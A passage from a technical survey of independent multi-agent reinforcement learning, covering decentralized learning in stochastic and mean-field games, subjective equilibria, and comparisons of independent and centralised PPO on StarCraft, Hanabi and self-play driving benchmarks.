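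The assumptions also exclude some easy cases. A perfect sensor gives some observations zero probability in some states, so β would be zero. Players can satisfy the proof's assumption by adding noise to their own observations, but the noise may not benefit them. The guarantee also assumes that the learners make enough visits to the windows that a best reply would reach. Jordan and Kamgarpour leave open which games satisfy this condition.

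### Learning without a potential or a shared schedule

*Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains*, by Etesami, does not require a potential. Each player maximises its long-run average reward. It sees its own local state exactly, and its own actions and payoffs, but does not know its own transition probabilities.

Low regret does not generally lead to a CCE in Markov games, but it does when players have separate dynamics, because each player alone then determines how often it visits its own states. Suppose Ruth and Omar have electric cars with separate batteries. If Ruth drives with a full battery on 30 percent of mornings and Omar does on 40 percent, both do so on 12 percent of mornings in the long run. A player's average reward is then a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each of its states, with weights that depend on the other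 players. This turns the Markov game into a one-shot game in which each player chooses these frequencies, and low regret leads to a CCE in one-shot games.

After every step, each player counts the transition it has just seen and adjusts its frequencies towards those that would have earned more. It recalculates its estimated transition probabilities and their margins of error only when its count for some state and action reaches a power of two. Unlike players in block methods, these players do not need a shared schedule.

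Each player's average regret, measured against the best fixed policy that depends only on its own state and tries every action with some minimum frequency, falls roughly as T^(−1/2) over T steps. The bound grows about linearly with the number of players. It depends on the time a player needs to visit all its own states (its cover time), not the time needed to visit every combination of all players' states. The bound applies only after a long initial period, which is about 4 × 10^11 steps with two states, two actions, a cover time of five steps and a minimum frequency of 5 percent for each state and action.

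The result is a CCE, so the players again need a common random draw to reproduce it. Separate dynamics do not make Nash equilibria easy to find, because every one-shot game is a special case of this model. Etesami proves, without giving a convergence rate, that the players' latest policies converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium under an extra condition called variational stability. This condition roughly means that the players' individual improvements, taken together, always point towards the equilibrium.

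## Very large populations of interchangeable players

In a city with thousands of drivers, each driver slows everyone else on the same road, however far apart they are, but only by a tiny amount. Suppose 1,000 drivers choose between the bridge and the river road every morning. If a share x of them takes the bridge, crossing it takes 20 + 20x minutes, while the river road always takes 30. When Ruth switches from the river road to the bridge, she raises x by 0.001. That lengthens every crossing by 0.02 minutes, or about one second, so she loses almost nothing by treating the traffic as given.

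Mean-field games extend this idea to the limit of infinitely many players. Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006) and Lasry and Lions (2007) introduced them independently. All players have the same actions and payoff function, and a player's payoff depends on how the population is distributed, not on which player does what.

### The mean-field equilibrium

*A Variational Inequality Approach to Independent Learning in Static Mean-Field Games* (Yardim, Cayci and He, 2025) studies games without states. In every round, each of N players picks one of K actions. A player who picks action a receives a reward of F(μ, a), a number between 0 and 1, plus random noise, where μ is the distribution of the players over the actions.

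A mean-field equilibrium is a policy π* that is a best reply when the population is spread exactly as π* prescribes:

Σ π*(a) F(π*, a) = max Σ π(a) F(π*, a),

where the sums run over the actions and the maximum over all policies π. With infinitely many players who all use π*, the spread would equal π* exactly. On the two roads, the equilibrium is to cross with probability 1/2, because both roads then take 30 minutes.

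With finitely many players, the spread fluctuates. If 100 drivers each toss a coin, the share on the bridge has a standard deviation of five percentage points, and with 10,000 drivers it has one of half a point. Suppose that a shift in the spread changes the payoffs by at most L times the size of the shift. Yardim and colleagues prove that if all N players use π*, none of them can gain more than

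4L/√N + (4 + 2√2)L/N

by deviating. The first term comes from the fluctuations and the second from the player's own weight in the population. For L = 1, the bound is 0.47 with 100 players and 0.04 with 10,000.

The fluctuations do not lengthen the average crossing on these two roads, because a crowded morning adds as much time as a quiet one saves. They matter when travel times respond unevenly to crowding. Suppose the bridge instead takes 30 minutes until half the drivers are on it, and one minute more for every further percentage point. Tossing coins is still a mean-field equilibrium, but crowded mornings now lengthen the crossing while quiet ones no longer shorten it. Ruth's crossing takes about 32.2 minutes on average with 100 drivers and 30.2 with 10,000. The excess over 30 minutes falls roughly tenfold when the population grows a hundredfold, consistent with 1/√N scaling.

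The bound is useful only if L stays moderate as players join. Yardim and colleagues include as a special case a classic model of radio channels, in which two players who choose the same channel both get nothing. One newcomer can therefore take away another player's entire payoff, however many players there are. This makes L proportional to N, so the bound grows with the population.

### Payoffs that fall with crowding

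Yardim and colleagues' learning results require monotone payoffs. For any two spreads μ₁ and μ₂,

Σ [μ₁(a) − μ₂(a)] [F(μ₁, a) − F(μ₂, a)] ≤ −λ Σ [μ₁(a) − μ₂(a)]²

must hold for some λ ≥ 0. Roughly, when players move towards certain actions, the payoffs of those actions must not rise on average relative to the others. If λ is above zero, the payoffs are strongly monotone and there is only one mean-field equilibrium. Roads and servers that slow down under load fit this condition, provided that the load on one does not affect the others too much.

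Monotonicity, like the variational stability that Etesami assumes, makes the players' improvements point towards the equilibrium. A monotone game need not have a potential. Yardim and colleagues give an example with three actions, in which the first action's reward falls as more players choose the second, while the second action's reward rises as more players choose the first. Two players can change actions in turn and return to their original actions with a total gain of 2/3, which would have to be zero if the game had a potential.

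### Keeping the players' policies together

In the easier version of the problem, each player sees a noisy payoff for every action after each round, as if a traffic report gave the day's travel time on every road. Player i then updates its policy by

πᵢ ← Proj[(1 − τη) πᵢ + η rᵢ],

where rᵢ lists the reported payoffs, η is the step size, and Proj again finds the nearest valid probabilities. Without the factor 1 − τη, this would be the projected ascent used in Markov potential games. The factor shrinks the old policy slightly in every round, and τ sets how strongly.

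The shrinking keeps noise from driving the players apart. All drivers face the same true travel times, but their reports differ a little. Without shrinking, a driver who by chance got a few favourable reports about the bridge would continue to favour it more than the others, because later reports would move everyone in the same direction. Yardim and colleagues use the step size 1/(τ(t + 2)) in round t. If we ignore the projection, each driver's policy is then essentially the average of all reports so far, divided by τ, so the noise averages out. The expected squared distance between a player's policy and the population's average policy falls as 1/t, although the players never communicate.

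The proof relies on this because the reports describe payoffs under the population's average policy, while the analysis requires payoffs under each player's own policy. The drivers themselves could follow different policies. If half always cross the bridge and the other half never do, nobody gains by switching, and the share on the bridge does not fluctuate.

However, the shrinking also pulls the players away from the equilibrium, towards using all actions equally. Suppose the alternative to the bridge is the forest road, which takes 35 minutes. In the mean-field equilibrium, 75 percent of drivers cross the bridge. If the reward for a trip is 1 minus its length in minutes divided by 50, and τ is 0.1, only 67 percent cross. The bridge then takes 33.3 minutes, and a driver who always crossed would save about half a minute on average.

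### Exploring without a coordinator

Real drivers usually learn only how long their own trip took. They have to try other roads to find out about them, but if everyone explores at once, they measure travel times in unusual traffic. In related problems, players first assign themselves numbers and then take turns exploring. Yardim and colleagues instead have each player explore at random times.

Players keep their policies fixed for a block of rounds. In each round, a player explores with probability ε by picking an action uniformly at random, and otherwise follows its policy. After exploring, it records K times the payoff for the action it took and zero for the others, as in the bandit algorithms that V-learning uses. At the end of the block, it applies the update above, using this record instead of the traffic report. Only a small share of players explores at any time, so traffic stays close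 to normal.

For monotone payoffs, Yardim and colleagues recommend ε = 1/√N and τ = N^(−1/4). With 10,000 players, about 100 explore in each round. Blocks get longer over time, from 70 rounds for the first to 462 for the hundredth, so that nearly every player explores at least once per block.

This method uses little of the data it collects. In the hundredth block, a player explores between four and five times but keeps only its latest record, and it does not use the payoffs it earns while following its policy. It therefore makes one update from one of 462 payoffs. An algorithm that used more of them might learn faster, but the proof does not cover it.

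### More players, more rounds

The table shows how the expected gain from deviating depends on the number of players N and the number of rounds T under the recommended settings, omitting constants and logarithms. The learning term disappears as the players gain experience, but the remaining error does not.

| What a player sees | Payoffs | Learning term | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs of all actions | Monotone | N^(1/2) / √T | N^(−1/4) |
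| Payoffs of all actions | Strongly monotone | N^(1/2) / √(λT) | N^(−1/3) / √λ |
| Own payoff only | Monotone | N^(3/4) / √T | N^(−1/4) |
| Own payoff only | Strongly monotone | N^(3/4) / √(λT) | N^(−1/3) / √λ |

When players see only their own payoffs, a larger population makes the mean-field approximation more accurate but slows learning. If the population grows from 100 to 10,000, N^(3/4) rises from about 32 to 1,000, and √T must rise by the same factor to hold the learning term constant. The players therefore need 1,000 times as many rounds, while the remaining error falls from about 0.32 to 0.1.

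T must grow as N² to bring the learning term down to the remaining error. That takes 10,000 rounds with 100 players and 100 million rounds with 10,000 players. At one trip per day, 100 million rounds is about 270,000 years. These figures leave out the constants, so they show how the guarantee scales and do not predict how long real drivers would take.

The slowdown comes from the recommended settings, which become more ambitious as the population grows. For any τ and ε, the bound for monotone payoffs is

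1/(τ²√(εT)) + ε/τ + τ + 1/(τ√N) + 1/(τ^1.5 N).

The first term, which describes the learning, does not contain N. If a million drivers use the settings recommended for 10,000, they need no more rounds than the 10,000 would, and their remaining error is somewhat smaller. So for a fixed accuracy, the guarantee does not get worse as players join. Halving every part of the error, however, takes about 256 times as many rounds and a population 16 times as large.

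The remaining error, which scales as N^(−1/4), is also larger than the 1/√N error from the mean-field approximation itself. With 10,000 players, these terms are 0.1 and 0.01. Yardim and colleagues leave open whether independent learners can close this gap, and whether they need to know N to choose good settings.

### Simulated traffic and the Tor network

Yardim and colleagues first tested the algorithm on artificial games with five actions and 20 to 1,000 players. Larger populations generally ended closer to equilibrium. When players saw only their own payoffs, populations of 1,000 were further from equilibrium early on, because their policies changed less often. This matches the trade-off in the bounds. A run with 1,000 players and 100,000 rounds took only about an hour on a single processor core.

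They also tried multiplicative weights, without the shrinking, on 1,000 players. The players tended to cycle or move away from equilibrium, which suggests that the regularisation matters in practice as well as in the proof.

For the traffic experiment, Yardim and colleagues used two weeks of road-sensor data from Zurich to estimate how travel times on three routes into the centre depend on how full the roads are. Simulated drivers then chose among the routes, and their policies approached the mean-field equilibrium, getting closer to it in larger populations. The sensor data broadly supported the assumption that fuller roads are slower. But travel time in the simulation depended only on a route's current load, so the experiment did not test whether the method works when jams last or spread. The travel-time formula printed in the paper's appendix is probably inverted, because it divides traffic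 flow by occupancy, which gives a speed rather than a travel time.

The other experiment ran on the real Tor network, which two to three million people use to communicate anonymously. Each user picks an entry server without central coordination. Every minute, 100 simulated users chose among five of these servers and learned from the measured response times. Yardim and colleagues report that the policies converged and the results were competitive.

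The Tor experiment is weaker evidence about large populations than the network's size suggests. Yardim and colleagues used only 100 learners to avoid burdening the network, so delays depended mostly on other people's traffic, and the learners adapted more to that traffic than to one another. For 100 players, the theory recommends τ and ε of about 0.32 and 0.1, but these values assume that everyone on the network runs the algorithm, so Yardim and colleagues used τ = 0.01 and ε = 0.3 instead.

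### Players with their own states

In many games, a player's situation changes from day to day. Suppose each driver has an electric car, and charging takes longer when more cars have low batteries. Ruth's state is her battery level, and her reward and next state depend on her current state, her action, and the share of drivers at each battery level.

A stationary mean-field equilibrium is a policy π* and a spread μ* over states that satisfy two conditions. First, if the spread starts at μ* and everyone follows π*, it stays at μ*. Second, π* is an optimal policy for a single player as long as the spread stays at μ*. Ruth then faces an ordinary MDP whose state is just her own battery level, so her table is the same size whether the city has ten cars or a million.

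Earlier algorithms for finding such equilibria needed a simulator that let them set or adjust the population's distribution, or a controller that gave every player the same policy. *Policy Mirror Ascent for Efficient and Independent Learning in Mean Field Games* (Yardim, Cayci and colleagues, 2023) removes both requirements. Its N players learn from a single continuous run, in which each sees only its own states, actions and rewards.

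As in the block methods, all players keep their policies fixed over the same periods while each estimates its Q-values. Each player waits several steps between updates to its Q-table, so that the population can settle and successive observations depend less on each other. At the end of each period, every player updates its policy with one mirror ascent step, which includes an added reward for randomising.

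The proof assumes that the population settles to a single spread under any fixed policy, and that players keep trying every action and reaching every state. It also requires the added reward to be strong enough that each exact update shrinks the policy's distance to the equilibrium by a constant factor. If every update halves the distance, ten updates reduce it about a thousandfold. The number of updates therefore grows only logarithmically with the desired accuracy, and most of the experience goes into estimating Q-values.

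If a controller keeps all policies identical, the N players come within δ of the equilibrium policy, plus an error of order 1/√N, after about 1/δ² steps. Independent players need about 1/δ^(2+a) steps, where a ≥ 0 depends on the game. Neither rate grows with N. Differences between independent players' policies can grow from one update to the next, so these players need more accurate estimates. If a is 2, reducing δ tenfold takes them 10,000 times as many steps, compared with 100 times as many with the controller. Yardim and colleagues suspect that better analysis could reduce the gap between the two rates.

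However, the players reach an equilibrium of the game with the added reward, which may differ noticeably from an equilibrium of the original game. In games without states, the players can reduce τ as the population grows, because monotone payoffs keep the learning stable. Here the added reward must stay above a threshold that depends on the game, so the bias does not vanish with more players or more data.

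### Subjective equilibria

Yongacoglu and colleagues study the outcomes that a finite number of independent learners reach when they use different policies. In their model, players may see everyone's state, or only their own state plus the full distribution of players across states, a summary of that distribution, or nothing about it.

The spread has far fewer possible values than the full state. With two battery levels and 10,000 cars, there are 2^10,000 joint states but only 10,001 possible spreads. With ten battery levels, however, there are about 3 × 10^30 spreads. A summary such as "light, moderate or heavy demand" would leave Ruth with 30 situations to learn about.

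Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that, for any number of players who see their own state and the spread of players across states, an exact Nash equilibrium exists in which all use the same memoryless policy. But independent learners usually have different policies while they learn, so it can matter which player is in which state. In one of the paper's examples, three players occupy places 0, 1 and 2. The first stays put once it reaches place 1 or 2, and the second always moves on to place 2. The third player, in place 0, sees one player in each place, but can't see whether the player in place 1 is the first, which will stay, or the second, which will leave. It could tell which if it remembered seeing the same spread a moment earlier.

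The "subjective" values that an independent player learns can also depend on its own policy. Suppose Omar crosses the bridge the day after each of Ruth's crossings and on no other day, and Ruth does not know this. If she crosses at random on half of all days, her crossings average 30 minutes, the same as the river road, so she sees no reason to change. If she alternated between the roads, she would have the bridge to herself whenever she crossed and would average 25 minutes over all her trips.

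In a subjective ε-equilibrium, every player's policy is within ε of the best according to its own subjective values. Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that such equilibria exist if players see the full state or the spread, and present an independent algorithm that reaches them. The algorithm adapts their satisficing paths to subjective values. If players see only a summary, the result needs an additional assumption. The result explains why independent learners may settle down, but it gives no convergence rate. The players may also not have found good replies and may be far from a Nash equilibrium, as Ruth is in the example.

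### Distinct roles and payoffs that rise with the crowd

Mean-field results do not apply when a few players have special roles. If one operator can close the bridge, that operator's choice affects every driver, however many there are, so the 1/N estimate of a single player's influence fails. A driver's prospects then depend on the operator's choice as well as on how the population is distributed.

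Payoffs that rise with popularity cause a different problem. Suppose each of two messaging apps is worth the share of people who use it. The equilibria are everyone using the first app, everyone using the second, and an even split. These payoffs are not monotone. A τ above 1 would make the regularised game monotone, but it would lead the players to the even split, where each app is worth half as much as it would be if everyone used it. The guarantee would then be vacuous, because its error term τ would exceed the whole range of payoffs.

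Finding equilibria can remain intractable even in the mean-field limit, as Yardim and colleagues point out, citing *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* (2024). For example, each player's payoff might be its average result from playing a two-player game against everyone in the population. A mean-field equilibrium is then a policy that is a best reply to itself, which is a symmetric Nash equilibrium of the two-player game. Any two-player game can be turned into a symmetric one, so a fast method for solving all mean-field games would also quickly find Nash equilibria in all two-player games, which is a PPAD-hard problem.

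Yardim and colleagues suggest that weaker conditions than monotonicity, including variational stability, might be enough for independent learning. Their proof would not carry over directly, because it relies on the players' policies converging to one another and to a single regularised equilibrium. It is also unclear whether the approach extends to games with states, where a policy affects how the population is distributed in future as well as current payoffs.

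## Independent PPO with neural networks

Most convergence theorems for independent learning do not cover neural networks, so researchers who use them judge a method mainly by how well the trained players perform. The usual method is independent PPO (IPPO), in which each player runs proximal policy optimisation, a policy-gradient method that keeps each update small. IPPO often does as well as methods that train with all players' information. But the standard tests involve fewer than 30 players, and most larger experiments train one network that all the players use.

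### One update

*Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) describes IPPO for players that see only part of the state. Each player uses two networks, which both take its own recent observations as input. The policy network returns a probability for each action. The value network, or critic, predicts the player's discounted future reward.

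The players first play for a while with fixed policies and record what they see, do and earn. Each player then works out how much better or worse things went than its value network had predicted. For the step at time t, the difference is

δ_t = r_t + γ V(o_{t+1}) − V(o_t),

where o_t is the player's observation. An action can also have later consequences, so the player adds the differences from the following steps with shrinking weights:

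A_t = δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

The result, A_t, is the estimated advantage of the action. If λ is 0, the player relies entirely on its next prediction, which may be wrong. If λ is 1, it relies on the rewards that followed, which are noisy. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues use γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, so the weights halve about every 11 steps.

Suppose Ruth sees only the queue in front of her, and her discount factor is 0.9. Her value network predicts −250 minutes this morning. She crosses in 20 minutes, and the next morning the network predicts −250 again. The difference for today is −20 − 225 + 250, or 5 minutes. If the next two differences are −4 and 2, and we ignore later ones, the advantage of crossing today is 5 − 3.4 + 1.5, or about 3 minutes.

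Finally, the player adjusts its policy. Let w be the new probability of the recorded action divided by the old one. The player changes its network to increase the average of

min[w A_t, clip(w, 1−ε, 1+ε) A_t],

where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range from 1−ε to 1+ε with the nearest end of the range. If Ruth crossed with probability 0.5 and ε is 0.2, she benefits from raising this probability to 0.6, but the formula gives her no credit for going further. If the advantage had been negative, she would have had no reason to go below 0.4.

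The player usually makes several passes over the same record. At the start w is 1 everywhere, so clipping only affects the steps after the first. Clipping is also not a strict limit, because all observations use the same network. A change Ruth makes for long queues may push her probability for short ones beyond 0.6.

The value network learns from the same record to predict returns more accurately, and a small bonus for randomness keeps the player exploring. The player then discards the record and collects a new one. IPPO therefore avoids the stale replay buffers that cause problems in independent deep Q-learning, but it uses each observation for only one update.

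### Clipping and non-stationarity

Clipping may also help the other players. When Omar went from crossing on a quarter of open mornings to crossing on all of them, Ruth's average crossing rose from 25 minutes to 40. If clipping limits him to about 30 percent of open mornings, her average rises only to 26 minutes, so her estimates remain nearly correct.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested IPPO without clipping on six maps of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which each unit is a player. Without any clipping, the players did badly on all six maps. Clipping the policy was essential, and clipping the value network helped on some maps. Lowering the learning rate of the unclipped version did not have the same effect, so clipping does more than slow learning. They argue that it prevents some of the disruption players cause one another, but the experiment does not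 isolate this effect, because clipping also helps single learners.

Small changes to each player's policy can still produce a large change in their joint behaviour. If ten players each raise the probability of their part of a joint action by 20 percent, the joint action becomes about six times as likely. With 27 players, it becomes about 137 times as likely.

*Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity* (Sun, Devlin and colleagues, 2022) therefore argues that the clipping range should depend on the number of players. Its analysis limits the sum of the distances that the players' policies move, measured by total variation. If every ratio stays within ε of 1, each policy moves by at most ε/2, so N policies move by at most Nε/2 in total. To keep this bound fixed, ε has to shrink in proportion to 1/N. A range of 0.2 for five players would correspond to 0.02 for 50. In the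 paper's StarCraft experiments, the best range depended strongly on the number of players.

Their theorem bounds a player's improvement from below by

(1/(1−γ)) [Σ U_j − 2Nγξα/(1−γ)].

Here U_j is the gain calculated for player j's change, α is the total distance moved, and ξ is the largest possible advantage. As printed, this bound cannot guarantee any improvement at the usual discount factors. The calculated gains add up to at most 2ξα, and the bound subtracts Nγ/(1−γ) times that maximum. With two players and γ = 0.99, the subtracted term is 198 times the largest possible total gain. Smaller steps don't help, because they reduce the subtracted term and the maximum gain in the same proportion. The theorem gives a reason to control the total distance moved, but the evidence that clipping controls it well enough comes from experiments.

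Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) provide more of that evidence in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, with tests on MAPPO, the version of PPO with a centralised critic. A clipping range of 0.05 made learning slower but steadier, while ranges of 0.2 and above often led to worse results. They also recommend at most ten passes over each record on hard tasks, although single learners often make tens of passes. They suspect that both limits help by keeping the players from changing too much at once.

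### Sharing one network

In most of these experiments, all players share one policy network and one value network. Each player feeds in its own observations, and the update uses records from all players, so in a battle with 27 soldiers, each time step provides up to 27 training examples for each network.

Sharing parameters between players can make a large difference. Yu and colleagues compared MAPPO with and without parameter sharing on ten StarCraft maps, and separate networks did worse on all ten. With separate networks, the median win rate fell from 88 to 11 percent on "6h_vs_8z", where six units fight eight stronger ones, and from 91 to 13 percent on "MMM2". One likely reason is that each separate network learned from only one player's experience.

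Sharing a network also restricts what the players can do. If Ruth and Omar see the same thing, they must cross with the same probability. On a single open morning, their shortest average trip is then 28.75 minutes, when each crosses with probability 1/4. If one crossed and the other took the river road, they would average 25 minutes. Adding the player's identity to the input, as Yu and colleagues do, removes this restriction and lets players who share a network take different roles.

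Sharing a network can fail even among players with the same role. LeRoy and Kolb (2025), in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, trained two observers, which spot targets, and two drones, which chase them. Players with separate networks earned about 125 on average. When the drones shared one network and the observers another, the average was −4. LeRoy and Kolb think a shared policy could not handle the variety in this task, but they did not test why it failed.

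Whether IPPO with shared networks counts as independent learning depends on the definition. After training, each player acts on its own observations, without a central controller or messages. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues therefore call IPPO independent, and note that sharing networks is its only use of centralised training. They do not call MAPPO independent, because its critic takes the full state as input.

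Under the strict definition, however, a player updates its policy only from its own experience. With a shared network, Omar's slow trips also change Ruth's policy. Somebody has to collect both drivers' records, or the updates calculated from them, so drivers who cannot pool their data cannot use this method. The strong StarCraft results for IPPO come from players with shared networks, so they show that a critic with local inputs can be enough, but not that separate learners would do equally well.

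### From 80 against 0 to 98 against 100

Before 2020, most research on cooperative players favoured centralised training. Earlier independent methods usually did worse than centralised ones on StarCraft, so IPPO's results were surprising. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues compared IPPO with early results for MAPPO from a concurrent paper, and IPPO did far better on two hard maps. When they gave their own implementation a critic that saw the full state, it did substantially worse than IPPO on several hard maps.

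Yu and colleagues then tuned both methods with equal care. The table gives median win rates in percent. The 2021 MAPPO figures are for the better of two critic inputs.

| Map | Year | IPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 2020 | 80 | 0 |
| corridor | 2021 | 98.4 | 100 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 2020 | 60 | 9 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 2021 | 84.4 | 88.3 |
| 25m | 2021 | 100 | 100 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 2021 | 69.5 | 93.8 |

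On "corridor", MAPPO went from losing every battle to winning nearly all of them. The 80-point gap therefore came from how researchers had set up MAPPO, not from a general weakness of centralised critics. It mattered in particular that Yu and colleagues rescaled the value network's targets during training and gave the critic each player's own observations as well as the global state. The global state alone left out information such as which actions the player had available. Giving the critic everyone's observations joined together worked badly, especially on maps with many players.

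IPPO and MAPPO performed about equally on most of the 23 maps. The largest gap was on "27m_vs_30m", where 27 soldiers fight 30. The number of players alone does not explain this gap, because both methods won every battle on "25m", where 25 soldiers fight 25.

In the card game Hanabi, the gap between IPPO and MAPPO did grow with the number of players. Players see one another's cards but not their own, and give hints so that the team can play its cards in order. MAPPO's critic also sees the player's own cards. With two players, IPPO averaged 24.0 out of a possible 25 and MAPPO averaged 23.9. With five, IPPO averaged 20.8 and MAPPO 23.0.

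Even here, some of the difference depends on the implementation. In *JaxMARL* (2023), a new implementation of IPPO scored 23.83 with three players, while Yu and colleagues' IPPO scored 23.25 and their MAPPO scored 23.77. The comparison did not include games with four or five players, where the gap had been larger.

### What a centralised critic changes

Kuba and colleagues showed that using joint Q-values can make policy gradients noisier, even though a centralised critic has more information. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result for players that see only part of the state. Its centralised critic estimates the value of the joint action given everyone's history, while a local critic estimates the value of one player's action given that player's history. Once both critics are accurate,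 they give the same expected gradient.

In one example, two players prepare breakfast. They earn 3 for cereal with milk, 1 for pickles with vodka, and nothing for the other combinations. If the second player chooses milk or vodka with equal probability, cereal is worth 1.5 on average. The local critic uses 1.5 every time the first player picks cereal, while the centralised critic uses 3 or 0, depending on the other player's choice. The average is the same, but updates based on the centralised critic fluctuate more.

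The local critic's values are harder to learn. The same action sometimes earns 3 and sometimes 0, so the critic has to estimate an average that changes whenever the other player's policy does. The centralised critic can learn its values from a few samples because each combination of actions always earns the same reward. Its values are therefore more accurate during training, but they make the policy updates noisier.

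A centralised critic also does not prevent relative overgeneralisation. In 50 runs of the climbing game with each type of critic, the players settled on the safe action. The policy update still averages over what the partner does, as Claus and Boutilier's players did even though they stored a value for each joint action.

In most of Lyu and colleagues' other experiments, the centralised and decentralised critics performed about equally, though the centralised one was less stable in a few tasks. When two players had to catch a target together, the centralised critic fell further behind as the grid grew from 4 × 4 to 12 × 12 squares.

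The proof about variance does not apply directly to IPPO and MAPPO. Their value networks usually predict future rewards from a state or observation, without using the latest actions, and both methods then compare this prediction with sampled rewards. In this setup, giving the critic extra information can reduce noise. Suppose an accident that Ruth cannot see delays everyone. A critic with information about the accident predicts lower rewards, so the delay is not attributed to her choice of road. A local critic cannot make this correction.

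Recent experiments support the idea that the better critic depends on the task. *TABX* (Lee, Oh and Lee, 2026) presents a battle simulator in which units see only a fan-shaped area in front of them. IPPO did better than MAPPO in three of eight scenarios, including two in which local observations were enough to judge how the battle was going. MAPPO's value estimates were much more accurate in two other scenarios, where enemies began out of sight or hidden in bushes. Lower value error went with higher returns (correlation −0.82). When teams trained by different methods played against each other, MAPPO had the best average result.

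### A clear win for centralised training

In *CoRe-MARL*, Chowdhury, Prapti and colleagues (2026) found a larger difference between MAPPO and IPPO in a simulation of six disaster-relief centres. Each day, every centre decides how much of its food to hand out, keep or send to the others. All centres receive the same reward, which depends mainly on the worst-served centre and on differences in service between centres. Over the last 100 training episodes, the average return was −5.68 with MAPPO and −17.81 with IPPO.

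The common reward may explain why global information helped so much. Each centre receives 29 numbers, including the previous day's service at every centre, but not the other centres' stocks or demand. The centralised critic receives 246 numbers, including every centre's observations and the shipments between each pair of centres. It is therefore harder for a local critic to determine whether its own centre's decision caused a low reward.

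The lead was smaller in 20 new simulated disasters. The figures below follow from Chowdhury and colleagues' results, rounded to whole percentages.

| Method | Demand served | Demand served at the worst-served centre |
|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 56% | 28% |
| MAPPO | 63% | 36% |
| No sharing between centres | 67% | 24% |
| Equal sharing of any surplus | 70% | 34% |

IPPO and MAPPO both served less of the total demand than centres that never shared anything, but MAPPO did better at the worst-served centre and earned the highest reward. MAPPO is clearly better than IPPO on this task. However, a simple sharing rule that needs no training served more people than MAPPO and came close to it on fairness, as MAPPO's advantage at the worst-served centre was too small to be statistically significant.

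Centralised critics also need more computing resources as the number of players grows. Their input grows at least linearly with the number of players if it includes information about every player. In the experiments for *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025), a multiplayer survival game, MAPPO had to run in fewer parallel copies of the game to avoid running out of memory.

### What success on a benchmark shows

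Players can score well on a task that does not require them to reason about what they cannot see. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) examined 37 scenarios from widely used benchmarks. They trained IPPO and MAPPO players with separate networks, once with memory and once with only the current observation as input. Memory improved performance significantly in 16 of the 37 scenarios.

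The benefit of memory varied greatly between benchmarks. Memory helped in all 12 scenarios modelled on StarCraft, all three simple games with moving particles, one of five robot-control tasks, and none of the 16 kitchens in the cooking game Overcooked. In five of these kitchens, players can see everything, so there is no reason to expect memory to help. Without those five, memory helped in 16 of 31 scenarios, or about half.

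Memory did not significantly help in Hanabi either, although hints from earlier turns are central to the game. Tessera and colleagues attribute this to IPPO and MAPPO failing to use memory well. Their test measures how much these trained players gained from memory, and players trained with a better method might gain more on the same task.

They also tested whether players coordinated. In 30 of the 37 scenarios, one player's past helped predict another's next action, even when the second player's own past was known. In 24 scenarios, players' simultaneous actions were related in ways that their current observations did not explain. Only the particle games passed all the tests for memory and coordination in every scenario. Most of the other benchmarks therefore provide little evidence about tasks that combine hidden information with difficult coordination.

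Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that IPPO remained vulnerable to relative overgeneralisation in a small hunting game with penalties. They suggest that StarCraft battles are easier because players can coordinate step by step instead of all having to make the right choice at once.

### New teammates

Players that train together can develop habits that work only with one another. If Omar always waits at a narrow bridge when Ruth flashes her lights, she may learn to drive onto it without checking, but a driver who learned elsewhere may not wait. LeRoy and Kolb cite earlier work in which players that won every game with their usual partners could lose every game with new ones.

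Their own experiment did not show such a drop. After training, they replaced one of the four players in each episode with a player trained with a form of deep Q-learning. IPPO players earned 129 on average with the replacement and 125 among themselves. A more elaborate method that changed teammates during training reached 175, but the difference from IPPO was not statistically significant. LeRoy and Kolb suggest that IPPO players cope with new partners because their training partners keep changing as they learn.

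This is weak evidence that IPPO generalises to new teammates. The standard deviations were about 150, and three of the four players in each test were still familiar. The players with shared networks did equally badly with old and new teammates, so their failure is little evidence of how they adapt to new ones.

Coordinating with human drivers is harder. According to *SPACeR* (2025), cars that learn only by driving among copies of themselves can diverge from human behaviour and may fail to coordinate safely with people. To address this, *SPACeR* adds a reward for driving that is likely under a model of human drivers.

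### Thousands of players, few networks

The largest experiments come from simulated driving, where a car usually learns among copies of itself, called self-play. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), up to 64 cars in each traffic scene share one PPO policy, but each car uses its own observations to choose its actions.

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) lists 1,024 agents, 16 parallel workers and 20 billion training steps. Its batch size equals 1,024 × 16 × 32 steps, which suggests that about 16,000 simulated cars supplied data at the same time, presumably spread over many scenes. According to *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026), the simulators Gigaflow and GPUDrive run hundreds to thousands of traffic scenes at once, and training only one policy saves computing time and memory.

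According to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), cars in Gigaflow averaged more than 3 million kilometres in simulation between incidents in which they collided or left the road. The other cars in this test used the same policy, so the figure does not show how safely the system would drive among cars that use other policies. *SHRED* (2026) reports that Gigaflow also used this policy for pedestrians and cyclists, who all moved according to the same bicycle model. SHRED instead gives each type of road user its own movement model, rewards and goals.

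Training more cars together does not always help. In *DriveZero* (2026), cars that trained by self-play, among up to ten others with the same policy, performed about as well as a car that trained among recorded and rule-based traffic, although the self-play version had twice as many updates.

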